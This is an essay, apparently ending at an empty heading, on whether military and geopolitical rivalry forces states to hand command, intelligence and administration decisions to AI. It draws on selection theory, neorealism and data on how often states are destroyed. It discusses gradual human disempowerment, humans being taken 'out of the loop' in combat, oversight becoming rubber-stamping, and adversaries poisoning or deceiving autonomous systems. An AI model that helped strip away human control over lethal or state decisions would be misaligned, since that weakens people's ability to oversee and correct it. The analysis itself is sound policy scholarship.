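# Does rivalry between states force them to delegate military and government decisions to AI?

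## The claim that rivalry forces states to hand decisions to AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect governments to let AI make decisions that officers and officials now make, and one of the main reasons they give is rivalry between states. They argue that a state that keeps people in charge will act more slowly than one that doesn't, and will fall behind until it either delegates too or loses its influence. The same reasoning is familiar from business, where a firm that falls far enough behind goes bankrupt. But states that perform badly usually survive, so it is an open question whether military and geopolitical competition can pressure governments as strongly as markets pressure firms.

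Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that an official or officer used to make. States could delegate decisions in three functions. Command is directing armed forces, including where units go, what they attack and when they stop. Intelligence is judging what other states are doing and intend to do. Administration is the civilian business of government, such as collecting taxes, paying benefits and enforcing rules.

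### The argument in its proponents' words

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because machines become the more competitive choice for almost every job. They list geopolitical competition first among the reasons states would go along with this, ahead of cheaper administration and tighter control for rulers. In their view, states will feel growing pressure to adopt AI to keep their power relative to others. Countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might find themselves "at a significant disadvantage in international relations" against states willing to give AI systems more power. Kulveit and colleagues add that the first state to adopt AI in military applications, economic planning and diplomacy gains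 most, which rewards early and aggressive adoption.

Kulveit and colleagues make the claim more strongly in some places than in others. They say only that states may be at a disadvantage if they don't hand decisions to AI, but they suggest that companies which insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive altogether. Their summary makes the strongest claim, that decision-makers "at all levels" face pressure to reduce human involvement and that those who resist will eventually lose their place to those who don't. It is easy to picture a company being replaced this way, but much less clear what this would mean for a country, and their passage on geopolitical competition doesn't explain it. They predict that if some countries forgo AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have the least say. In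 that scenario, the countries that abstain are weaker but still exist.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, makes the military version of the argument. He now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, he said that senior American officers want humans to stay "in the loop" because AI systems make mistakes and human judgement is valuable. But he thinks that what works on the battlefield will ultimately determine whether humans stay in the loop, and that an enemy that reacts faster may push armed forces into a change they dislike. He cited Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" and made decisions that were bad but faster. Scharre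 compares this to high-frequency trading, where algorithms act within milliseconds and no human can step in. He thinks warfare could eventually reach what some Chinese scholars have called a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow, though getting there may take several decades.

Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, March 2026) lays out the steps. One side fields drone swarms too large and changeable for human defenders to handle. The other side responds by giving its own systems more autonomy. As people on both sides pass more tasks to machines, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, they can no longer supervise them all and have to trust the system.

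In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues to armed forces. They similarly argue that military leaders will "inevitably conclude" that faster and possibly cheaper systems should replace human operators, and that holding back may look irresponsible. But they also suggest that each nation might do best to insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control, since a fully autonomous opponent could be more dangerous than a human one. If so, rivals could all prefer that humans stay in command, yet each still feel pressure to replace them.

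Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and wrote his doctoral thesis on whether technology determines history, made the general argument in another interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that technology only opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the rest either adopt it or lose resources to the fitter group. Dafoe was answering the social constructivists, a school of historians and sociologists who study particular inventions up close and find people making choices based on their interests and ideologies, rather than technology acting on its own. Some of these critics also object that talk of inevitability excuses the people who choose. Dafoe replies that close-up methods are poorly suited to explaining patterns that run over centuries.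 The two views conflict less than they seem to. Officials do choose, and to say that rivalry "forces" them can only mean that refusing harms their state more than it can bear for long. Researchers can look for that harm in the historical record.

### Degrees of delegation

States can delegate decisions to AI to different degrees. Suppose an aircraft approaches a warship. At the lowest degree, the AI system only gives *advice*, marking the aircraft as probably hostile, and an officer decides what to do. With *action on human approval*, the system selects the target and prepares the shot but fires only if the officer consents. Under *human supervision*, it fires by itself while the officer watches and can call it off. At the highest degree, it acts *without approval or supervision*. Military writers usually describe humans as "in the loop" when the system cannot act without their consent, "on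 the loop" when they supervise it, and "out of the loop" when they do neither. The same scale applies to a benefits office, where software may recommend a payment, prepare it for an official to sign, make it while an official monitors the results, or make it without approval or monitoring.

High degrees of delegation predate modern AI. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that since at least the 1980s, countries have had air and missile defences with an automatic mode for attacks that arrive too fast for humans to respond. Once people switch the mode on, the machine detects and shoots down incoming threats by itself. Forces have rarely used these modes in combat. Scharre imagines the same arrangement along a whole front, where commanders, like a coach on the sidelines, could change the general instructions but not intervene in the fighting.

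The degree of delegation in practice may differ from the degree written into the rules. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, warns that short decision windows and people's tendency to trust automated output turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Frank Kendall went further when he was US Air Force secretary, saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose" (quoted in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, 2024). He accepted that humans could watch what the AI was doing, but thought a side that tried to intervene would lose. People who can't intervene are hardly supervising, so his position is closer to the top of the scale than its wording suggests.

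Pressure to use AI is different from pressure to let it make the decision. The passage on states in Kulveit and colleagues moves within two sentences from states that adopt AI to states that give it more power. A ministry could buy a great deal of AI and use it only for advice. Scharre wants the United States to adopt military AI faster and to keep it under human control, and he treats these aims as compatible. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* accepts that people add real value in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel, and argues for removing them only where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive.

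War may push states to give AI more authority as well as to use more of it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that military pressure makes decision-makers more willing to grant AI systems riskier permissions, such as access to sensitive military data. One route is that conflict weakens a country's capacity to supervise and correct important decisions, and the paper finds the case for this strongest in fragile states with long wars. It also says that AI could strengthen this capacity by improving record-keeping and reducing corruption, and that the effect depends largely on whether the systems mostly assist human oversight or replace it. No one has yet measured how often the hypothesized mechanism operates.

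### What the argument needs

When a firm fails, its creditors sell its equipment, its customers go elsewhere, and its methods disappear unless someone else uses them too. A failing state, however, usually keeps its territory, its population and its seat at the United Nations, and often its government. Kenneth Waltz's theory of international politics, which likens states to firms in a market, is the best-known attempt to apply the logic of competition to states despite this difference. Rendall, a scholar of international relations, points out that survival alone is easy, since states as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage it, but surviving as a *great power* is hard. A government can therefore tolerate a lot of inefficiency if it only wants to continue existing, but much less if it wants to remain a great power.

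For rivalry to force delegation on a state because of how it performs, four things have to hold together:

1. Delegation improves performance. A state that lets AI decide fights, spies or governs better than one that does not.
2. Worse performance causes losses to rivals, and not just waste or annoyance at home.
3. Those losses are large enough, and come early enough, to remove the state or make it change.
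4. The state could not get the same performance with humans still deciding.

The first step in the argument is weaker than enthusiasm for speed implies. In Work's question the machine's decisions are bad, so delegation helps only where the benefit of speed outweighs the harm from bad decisions. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were in the loop both times, but CNAS reports that automation contributed to their failure to understand what the system was doing. After the second incident the military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq, which made it less useful than a slower system that stayed in service. Enemies can also attack the automation itself. ARI lists poisoned data, deceptive inputs and electronic warfare among the ways to turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness.

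Links two and three depend on war, or on a peacetime pressure that has the same effect. Armed forces tend to be conservative about new methods partly because, as Scharre says, nobody knows what will work until they fight. He says military AI is held back today by slow bureaucracies, slow purchasing and cultures that resist uncomfortable change. Those are symptoms of weak competition. A company that faced closure next quarter couldn't survive with them, but the American armed forces evidently can, at least for now.

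Advocates and sceptics of autonomy dispute the fourth link most directly. War Room (2026) sets out the standard case for keeping people involved, which is that humans and machines each have decision-making abilities the other lacks, so the two together should outperform either alone. The essay then objects that the team can still do worse if fitting a human into a process that runs at machine speed spoils the process. This is a good objection where milliseconds count, but it has little bearing on a decision that takes a week. Some orders also depend on human understanding. A commander can tell a person to use force in self-defence but not to start a war, and expect them to work out what that means in the situation they face. Scharre doubts that AI systems would grasp the consequences in the same way, though he admits that they might.

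The argument needs all four links to hold, so modest doubts about each one add up. If each link had an 80% chance of holding and the links were independent, the whole argument would have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The links probably aren't independent, because very fast combat makes both the first and the fourth more likely. That is why the argument looks strong for missile defence and much weaker for a tax office.

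### Four channels of pressure

Selection pressure is the degree to which a practice spreads because those who use it survive, grow or attract imitators more than those who don't. Among states, it can work through four channels that require different kinds of evidence.

*Elimination* happens when rivals destroy or absorb states that lack a practice. Similarly, a corner shop that can't match the supermarket's prices closes, leaving fewer shops run the old way. People usually have this mechanism in mind when they compare states to firms.

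*Decline* means that the state survives but loses power, territory or influence. A local newspaper that never built a website may likewise keep printing for years, with fewer and fewer pages and readers. This won't necessarily make its editor change course, because a declining organization can tolerate its decline. It can also take a gamble to try to reverse it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automating even nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

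*Emulation* is copying a practice that appears to have worked for someone else. For example, a café owner sees a queue next door, where customers order by phone, and sets up the same system without knowing whether it caused the queue. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) quotes a military example from Scharre, who says that if large AI-controlled swarms proved successful, other armed forces might have to adopt them to survive. Although the threat in this example is elimination, the practice would spread by copying, mostly among armed forces that had never lost a battle to a swarm.

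*Anticipation* operates even earlier, when a state adopts a practice because it fears that a rival will gain from it first, much as parents hire an exam tutor because they suspect that other parents already have. Work's question about Terminators is an example, since it concerns what competitors *might* do. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes nations that feel compelled to join the race for human-level AI because they fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

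Elimination and decline require delegation to actually work. Emulation requires only that it seems to have worked somewhere, and anticipation only that a government believes it soon will. States could therefore hand over decisions under pressure from rivals even if the first link were false and delegation made them worse at fighting. Fear of rivals may also have much less effect than the talk about it suggests. The race Aguirre describes is to build powerful AI, and a state could win it while its generals still made every decision themselves. According to interviewer Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her October 2025 conversation with Scharre, he rejects the phrase "arms race" even for spending, because AI then made up roughly 1% of the American defence budget. He saw the real contest as one over which military's culture could absorb the technology.

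## How selection among states is supposed to work

Rivalry could spread a practice among states even if no government understood why it worked. Economists first used this idea to explain how firms behave, and Waltz later applied it to states.

### Firms that survive without calculating well

Economists in the early twentieth century usually assumed that a firm works out which action will earn the most and takes it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that a manager can't follow the rule "maximize profit" when the future is uncertain, because each action could lead to a range of results, and the ranges overlap. If one investment pays more on average than another but could also lose more, neither is simply "the maximum". Alchian thought economists could still predict which kinds of firm would prevail, because firms survive in a market if they make a profit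 and fail if they make losses, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the cars on that road are still moving. An observer might think their drivers had planned ahead, though they chose the road by chance.

The drivers' intentions don't matter in this example, and Alchian thinks the same can be true of managers. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says in a survey that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour anyway. According to Scharre, senior American officers want humans to stay in the loop. If selection among armed forces were strong enough, their preference would likewise make little difference in the long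 run.

Alchian argues that managers who can't calculate the best action copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, rather than acting blindly. Copying also spares them the blame for a bad idea of their own. Some copy badly and find something better by accident. Alchian therefore compares imitation to heredity in biology, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. The theory also had a partly military origin. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of his article, traces his interest in uncertainty to his work on military systems at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

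### From firms to states

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) never cites Alchian, but Rendall's *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (2022) finds Alchian's influence "unmistakable". Waltz founded neorealism, which explains world politics by the situation states are in rather than by their leaders or ideologies. Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* describes a situation in which no authority stands above states, so each has to provide for its own security. He thinks a theorist can infer from this how states will have to compete and adjust "if they are to survive and flourish", just as an economist can reason about a market without studying each company in it.

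In Waltz's theory, competition removes or weakens states with unsuitable policies, and the others imitate the successful ones. He calls this imitation socialization, but emulation is a clearer name, because socialization can also mean pressure to adopt what other states treat as normal, whether or not it improves performance. Selection can work even on governments that never look ahead.

Waltz insisted that his theory couldn't predict the foreign policy of any particular state. Alchian had given the same warning about individual firms. So even if both theories were right, a government could not conclude from them that it must hand its command decisions to AI by some date. They could only support the claim that, if delegation helps, then over a long period more of the leading states will probably delegate.

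### Does AI delegation meet the conditions for selection?

For selection to favor a practice, states must differ in whether they have it (variation), those that have it must do better because of it (differential success), and the practice must last long enough for the advantage to accumulate (retention).

Variation is the easiest requirement to meet, but it isn't automatic. Alchian points out that competition selects only among the actions people have actually tried, not all those they could have taken. If every great power keeps officers in charge of a certain decision, rivalry can't favor delegating it to a machine, however well the machine would have decided. This could happen in the situation Fujimoto and Benz describe, where rivals all prefer that humans stay in command. But a single state that delegated the decision would supply the variation, perhaps by accident. An armed force could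 buy the same system as its rival, train fewer people to supervise it, and end up delegating more than its rival without anyone having chosen to.

Differential success is harder to show, because the outcome of a war depends on much besides a state's policies. Rendall quotes the legal scholar John Setear, who asks whether Switzerland and Sweden really ran their foreign policies so much better than Belgium and Norway, which Germany invaded in the Second World War. If geography explains most of the difference, their fates are weak evidence of how good their policies were. Similarly, a state that delegated to AI and won might have won because of its industry or its allies.

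Luck matters more when there are few contests. Alchian illustrates luck with a game from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players draw level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by chance alone, so we can't conclude that a long-lived firm is well run unless we know how many firms started. Great powers also rarely fight each other, so there are few chances for a good practice to make a difference. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, counts only four wars between European great powers from 1815 to 1914.

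Selection among states is less reliable when they fight few wars. Suppose, for illustration, that delegating command to AI raised a state's chance of winning a war from 50% to 60%, which would be a large effect. If the state fought five wars with independent results, it would still have about a 32% chance of losing most of them. Over 101 wars, that chance would fall to about 2%. Firms in a market can compete thousands of times in a few years, but great powers may not fight five wars against comparable opponents in a century.

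States also form alliances against each other, which firms usually don't. Waltz expects that when one state grows too strong, others may arm and combine against it. If AI gave one country a large advantage, its rivals could offset part of that advantage by forming an alliance, without delegating any decisions to AI themselves.

Retention may be the weakest of the three. Rendall says that selection requires reasonably stable traits, because otherwise their bearers have no consistent advantage. He thinks that in states, lasting resources, institutions and strategic culture (settled beliefs about how to deal with other states) play the part of genes. A rule about human approval is much less durable. One government can abolish it and the next can restore it, and both may leave office before any war shows whether the change mattered. The technology also changes quickly, so the system that wins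 a war may not be the one that other states later buy.

The automatic modes in air and missile defences have outlasted many governments because they are part of the equipment. Delegation would probably also last where a ministry had dismissed the people who used to do the work, since the next government couldn't restore their judgement by changing a rule. Selection is therefore more likely to act on delegation that is hard to reverse than on delegation that depends on a policy document.

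### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose criticized Alchian's analogy in 1952, in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*. In nature, competition is harsh because organisms produce more offspring than can survive. Penrose, whom Rendall quotes, saw nothing in the way people create firms that would ensure equally harsh competition. She also did not think real markets were so competitive that "only the best adapted firms" could survive. A mediocre company may last for decades if no better one comes along to take its customers.

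Rendall argues that her objection applies even more strongly to states, because states seldom destroy one another, as Waltz himself accepted. It is also harder to start a state than a firm. An entrepreneur can start a rival firm in a week, but a new state needs territory, and existing states already hold almost all of it. A badly run state can also keep taxing its citizens, who can't move to another state as easily as a firm's customers can switch to a competitor.

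Penrose's second complaint was that biological analogies leave out human purposes. Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* quotes a passage in which she wrote that they surround the growth of firms with an aura of "naturalness" and even inevitability. Her example was John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to breeding a fine rose, which requires sacrificing the buds around it. Levallois connects her suspicion of these analogies with her politics and her opposition to McCarthyism, though he doesn't claim that these dictated it. Late in life she told another economist that she had revised her opinion.

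This second complaint is less damaging than the first, because Alchian said that people act with purposes and doubted only whether those purposes determine the outcome. But Penrose's warning applies to officials who say that rivalry leaves them no choice about AI. They may be describing real pressure, or presenting a decision they wanted to make as unavoidable.

### Rendall's repair: influence instead of survival

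Waltz answered the point that states rarely die by comparing them to large firms in an industry that a few such firms dominate. These firms seldom go bankrupt, but their fortunes still rise and fall, and the fitter ones are more likely to reach the top and stay there. Rendall thinks this is a good reply but notes that it changes the meaning of fitness from the ability to survive to the ability to lead.

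Rendall makes the change explicit by defining a state's fitness as its *expected influence* over international relations. The word "expected" keeps the definition from being circular, because a fit state may still end up with little influence through bad luck, just as a predator may happen to catch the faster of two gazelles. He uses influence rather than power because a state may have power that it doesn't use, as the United States did between the world wars. He makes no assumption about what leaders want. He expects only that countries that reach the top rank and stay there will usually act as if they sought influence, whatever they believe they are doing.

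Rendall doesn't discuss AI, but his account implies that pressure to delegate would fall mainly on great powers. Some former great powers dropped out of the competition and survived. Rendall also expects selection at the top to favour risky policies, since states that avoid gambles rarely become great powers. So if delegating command to AI made a state more influential but also more likely to suffer a disaster, the practice could still spread among the leading powers. A theory that assumed states maximize their security would predict that it wouldn't spread.

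Influence includes being copied, so a trait can spread even if it ruins the first state to adopt it. Rendall's example is modern nationalism, which helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germany then copied it, unified, and eclipsed France. Whether a trait helps a state can also depend on the time span. Extreme nationalism helped Germany and Japan mobilize their resources in the 1930s, but later united their enemies and led to their defeat. Delegating decisions to AI might similarly give a state an advantage for several years before the harm appeared, long enough for others to copy it.

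Rendall's revision narrows Waltz's theory from every state to mainly a handful of great powers, and the fewer the competitors, the more the outcome depends on luck. It also weakens the claim that rivalry forces states to delegate to AI. A government can refuse if it is willing to give up its rank, and the theory predicts only that its influence will probably shrink.

### Selection inside the state

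Leaders have to stay in power at home as well as protect their state from rivals, and these aims can conflict. Biologists face a similar problem in explaining altruism. A group of animals may do better if its members take risks for each other, but within the group the selfish ones may leave more offspring. *Multilevel selection* is the theory that competition between groups and competition within them happen at the same time and can favour opposite traits. Rendall thinks Waltz overlooked this, because Waltz expected leaders to put national security first even when they might lose their position by doing so.

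For decades, domestic competition held back nationalism even though international competition favoured it. After the Napoleonic Wars, European monarchs could see that nationalism made armies stronger, but it also threatened their right to rule, so they removed or sidelined the people who promoted it. It became widespread only when governments learned to use it for their own ends, and then both kinds of competition favoured it.

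AI delegation could meet the same resistance. A general who hands decisions to a machine may weaken his own service, and an elected leader may lose office over a single lethal mistake. Domestic competition could also favour delegation, for instance if a ruler trusted software more than his officers. Whether domestic or interstate competition matters more should depend on how hard states compete. Rendall quotes researchers on firms who expect employees to be hard-working and loyal where competition between groups is frequent and severe, and lazy and self-interested where it is rare and weak. If the same holds for armed forces, long periods of peace would give the interests of officers and politicians more weight than the demands of the battlefield.

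Rendall also explains how organizations can survive without doing everything competition seems to demand. Firms owned and managed by their workers tend to protect jobs rather than maximize profit, yet many survive for decades against ordinary companies. They are rare mainly because people seldom start them. Their workers may try harder and need less monitoring, which makes up for the lost profit. Rendall thinks democracies survived the Cold War in a similar way. The Soviet Union competed harder for influence, but from a smaller economic base.

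This is a partial answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that power may shift to the states whose people have the least say. A democracy could keep humans in important decisions and remain a great power if its other strengths made up for deciding more slowly. But the advantages Rendall describes depend on people working well and sharing what they know. If AI took over most of that work, those advantages would do less to make up for slower decisions.

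### States that calculate

The other main explanation of how states behave assumes that they think ahead. Mearsheimer, one of the best-known realists, criticizes Waltz for refusing to assume this and relying on selection instead. He argues that a theory that can't predict what great powers will do can hardly predict the results. In the rationalist account, governments study their rivals, estimate each strategy's gains, losses and chances of success, and consider long-term effects as well as immediate ones. They still make mistakes, because rivals hide their weaknesses and nobody knows beforehand how armed forces will perform in battle.

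This difference first affects when states would delegate. On the selection account, states adopt a practice after it has brought success somewhere, or the states that lack it lose ground. Calculating states could delegate before any AI system had won a war, because they expected an advantage. This channel, anticipation, avoids the problems of few wars and weak retention. Calculating states would also choose more carefully what to delegate. A government that weighs risks against benefits would let machines shoot down missiles if humans were too slow, but would keep humans in charge of decisions where an error could be fatal and a few hours' delay would do no harm. Since it considers long-term effects, it might refuse a system that would win the next battle but that it couldn't control later.

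But calculation can also push states towards more delegation than they would like. Mearsheimer argues that if some great powers are reckless, careful ones have good reason to seek more power and take more risks, because they can't rely on deterrence or on their allies. This may alarm the reckless states further. A careful government that expected its rival to automate command rashly might automate early as well. It might also be wrong about the rival, which has an incentive to exaggerate what its AI can do.

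Rendall doubts that states are rational enough for this theory. Leaders' interests can differ from those of their countries, and he finds it absurd to describe Hitler's foreign policy as a rational search for German security. He has a point about such cases, but states don't need to calculate perfectly to delegate decisions to AI. They only need enough foresight to fear falling behind. If great powers start to hand over command before any state has won or lost a war by doing so, that fear will explain their decision better than selection.

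## How often states are destroyed

Elimination can spread a practice among states only if rivals destroy states fairly often and mostly destroy those without the practice. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota, made the first systematic study of which states die and why. She found that states died regularly until 1945 but have died very rarely since, and that a state's power had little to do with whether it survived.

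### Fazal's count

Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state, so a country can die while keeping its people and borders. Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) counts some occupations as violent state deaths, including those of Afghanistan and Iraq after the American invasions, although the United States didn't want either country's territory. States can also die peacefully, by joining another state or dissolving into several new ones.

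Fazal writes that from 1816 to 1945 a state disappeared from the map every three years on average, when there were only about a third as many states as today. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Her book *State Death* (2007) gives a larger share, half of the countries on a map of 1816, partly because it includes states that disappeared peacefully. Anonymous study notes on her 2004 article, posted on Knowt as *State Death in the International System*, give the article's totals as 50 deaths among 202 states since 1816, 35 of them violent. These totals are second-hand, so they deserve less trust than the figures Fazal published herself.

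State death is also less final than bankruptcy. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, and Fazal says nationalist resistance to the conqueror is an important predictor of whether they do. Poland regained its independence more than a century after its neighbours divided it.

### Which states die

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, used event history analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The method follows each state year by year and estimates how its characteristics change its risk of dying in a given year, if it has survived until then. The states that never died are as informative as the ones that did. If Fazal had studied only the dead states, she might have noticed that many were weak but not that many weak states survived.

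Fazal tested whether *buffer states*, which lie between two rivals, are especially likely to die. Each rival might be content to leave the buffer alone, but each fears that the other will take it first and gain strength and a better position, and neither can credibly promise not to. Poland was such a buffer in the eighteenth century, when Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it among themselves in three stages. Fazal compared buffers with other states while controlling for power, alliances and whether the year was before or after 1945. According to Knowt, she measured power with an index of national capabilities.

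Fazal reports that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, that violent death "virtually ceases after 1945", and that power is only tenuously related to survival. According to the Knowt notes, buffer states faced about 2.4 times the risk of violent death that other states did, and the risk after 1945 was about 6% of what it had been. According to the same notes, her results hardly changed when she left out the deaths of the Second World War or added the Soviet Union's satellites.

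The result about power most weakens the idea that the threat of elimination could force states to delegate to AI. If a state's combined military and industrial resources make little difference to whether it survives, how it makes decisions probably matters even less. Location matters more, and adopting AI doesn't change it. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, uses a much broader definition of a state and similarly finds that strength isn't related to state death and that states which win conflicts don't survive longer. Gleditsch, a political scientist who reviewed the book, reads its evidence as showing that defeat does raise the risk of death. Both could be true if losing a war is dangerous but winning one gives no lasting protection.

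This result has two limitations. The index measures a state's resources, not how well it uses them, and AI delegation is supposed to help armed forces mainly by making better or faster use of what they have. The sample is also small. With only about 35 violent deaths, a statistical test can easily miss a moderate effect, so a weak link in the data doesn't prove that power had no effect.

### Conquest of whole states and of pieces

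Rivals can also take part of a state's territory and leave the rest. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) collected new data on attempts at conquest and found that states largely stopped trying to take over whole countries but still tried to seize parts of them. He found that earlier studies, which had concluded that conquest declined sharply after 1945 and almost stopped after 1975, greatly underestimated how often states tried to seize part of a country.

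The method of conquest changed too. Before 1945, states often began a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Now they more often seize a small area quickly and try to avoid a war over it, a strategy called a *fait accompli*. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the other side may decide that fighting isn't worth it. Altman still calls this a calculated gamble. Argentina lost one in 1982, when it took the Falkland Islands and Britain retook them by force.

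A state that loses an island or a strip of borderland this way survives, so these seizures count as decline rather than elimination. The risk of such a seizure might still give states a reason to delegate some decisions, because autonomous sensors and drones could guard a remote border where no soldiers are stationed and respond before the attacker had settled in. But a machine that fired on the first intruders could start a war that both governments wanted to avoid.

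Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first attempt to conquer an entire internationally recognized state since Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, according to Fazal. Later that year, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was annexing four provinces, almost one-fifth of Ukraine's territory (Not Even Past, *Putin's Effort to Make Conquest Acceptable Again*). By December 2025, Ukraine had fought its much larger neighbour for almost four years, and CNAS wrote that it was still unclear whether a peace agreement would be reached. Ukraine had lost control of a good deal of land, but its government still ran its own foreign policy, so by Fazal's definition the state had not died.

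Smaller conquests have continued alongside the war. An essay posted by Vandenbroeck in 2025, which opens with the text of Fazal's article *Conquest Is Back*, cites Azerbaijan's 2023 takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh, which drew little response from other countries. According to the essay, attempts as large as Russia's will probably remain rare for now. The danger is greater for places that most governments don't recognize as states, and for buffer states such as Mongolia if the rivals on either side of them fall out.

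### Why states stopped conquering each other whole

Whether the decline will last depends on what caused it. Fazal attributes it mostly to a norm against territorial conquest, a shared standard that taking another state's land by force is wrong. Woodrow Wilson promoted the norm after the First World War, and governments wrote it into the Covenant of the League of Nations and later the UN Charter. Some states obey it because they can't imagine doing otherwise, others because they want stable borders or fear punishment. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro emphasize the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. In a Vox interview reprinted in The Weaker Party's *what's the difference?* (2022), they argue that the pact denied conquerors the legal right to keep what they took. But Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union all took over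 other countries in the dozen years after the pact, so the legal change can't have been enough by itself to stop conquest.

American enforcement may be what was missing. The United States came out of the Second World War much stronger than its allies and wanted no more territory, so it gained from keeping borders fixed. When Iraq annexed Kuwait, an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences change. Vandenbroeck sees signs of such a change in 2025, when the United States refused to name Russia as the aggressor in UN votes and Donald Trump would not rule out using force to gain territory.

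Nuclear weapons gave the great powers a strong reason to avoid fighting each other, but they explain less about the survival of the many states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. A coalition pushed Iraq out of Kuwait, but none has pushed Russia out of Ukraine, partly because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons.

Conquest may also have become less profitable. As international trade grew, states could buy resources they might once have seized, and nationalist resistance makes occupied territory expensive to hold. If AI allowed a state to watch and police a hostile population with few soldiers, occupation would become cheaper and conquest might become more attractive.

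Altman uses his data to argue that states were avoiding war rather than following a norm against taking territory. If they had come to believe that taking territory is wrong, they should have given up small seizures as well as large ones, but they mostly gave up the kinds of conquest likely to cause a war. He sees the change in conquest as a symptom of war's decline. That view assumes war has declined, which the political scientist Bear Braumoeller disputes. According to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, the central finding of his book *Only the Dead* is that the frequency of interstate war has shown no overall rise or fall since 1816.

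A defender of the norm could also reply that governments enforce it unevenly. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 brought sanctions and little else, while its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought a much stronger reaction. States that expect this pattern would keep taking small pieces of territory even if the norm protected whole countries well.

Lemke's *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) tests whether state death became less likely after 1945 and examines how the norm might have helped through trade, international organizations and superpower support. The data cover only the developing world. They include recognized states and *territorial contenders*, groups that govern a population and territory without diplomatic recognition, as Somaliland does. Death became less likely after 1945 only for the contenders, which is hard to reconcile with a norm that is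 supposed to protect recognized states. Lemke concludes that the earlier finding about the norm doesn't hold once developed countries are excluded.

His result suggests that a worldwide norm matters less than it seemed, and that causes specific to richer countries, such as nuclear alliances and dense trade, matter more. It isn't conclusive, because colonial empires ruled much of the developing world before 1945, leaving fewer recognized states there to compare. His definition of state death is also unusual. Gleditsch points out that it includes cases where a contender replaces the government, which most people would call regime change.

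A state whose borders are secure, for whatever reason, is under less pressure to govern and fight well. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who has shown that fixed borders free the leaders of weak states from having to defend their territory. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbours out.

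### States missing from the standard list

Fazal's 2004 article used the list of states compiled by the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars. For the years before 1920, the list includes a country only if it had a large enough population and both Britain and France had recognized it by setting up formal diplomatic missions. Britain and France, whose empires destroyed many African and Asian states, therefore in effect decided which of those states were counted.

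*State Membership in the International System* describes how Fazal loosened this rule for the 2007 book to include places that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France. She searched British and French archives for the treaties and checked that each new entry had a large enough population. The added states were not a random sample. Fazal found that African and Asian countries with only commercial treaties were more likely to die than countries in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted European embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab, Sindh and Nagpur but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it often invaded afterwards.

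Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths count more states in their International System(s) Dataset, whose second version they describe in a 2020 codebook. An earlier version lists 363 sovereign states between 1816 and 2011, compared with 202 in the notes on Fazal's article. Some lasted only a few decades, such as Dagestan (1834–1859) and Herat (1829–1863), according to a review of their book *Before Colonization* in the Asian Review of Books. The number of states falls from the start of their data in 1816–20. Many of the states that disappeared, including Korea, Cambodia and Fiji, became independent again when colonial rule ended.

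Including these states makes the nineteenth century look much more dangerous, especially outside Europe, and makes elimination look like a stronger force than the standard list implies. How much stronger depends on what counts as a state. Fazal, Lemke, Butcher, Griffiths and other researchers behind several of the competing lists discuss that question in a joint article, *Conceptualizing and Operationalizing the "Interstate System"* (2025).

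### How fast elimination could spread delegation

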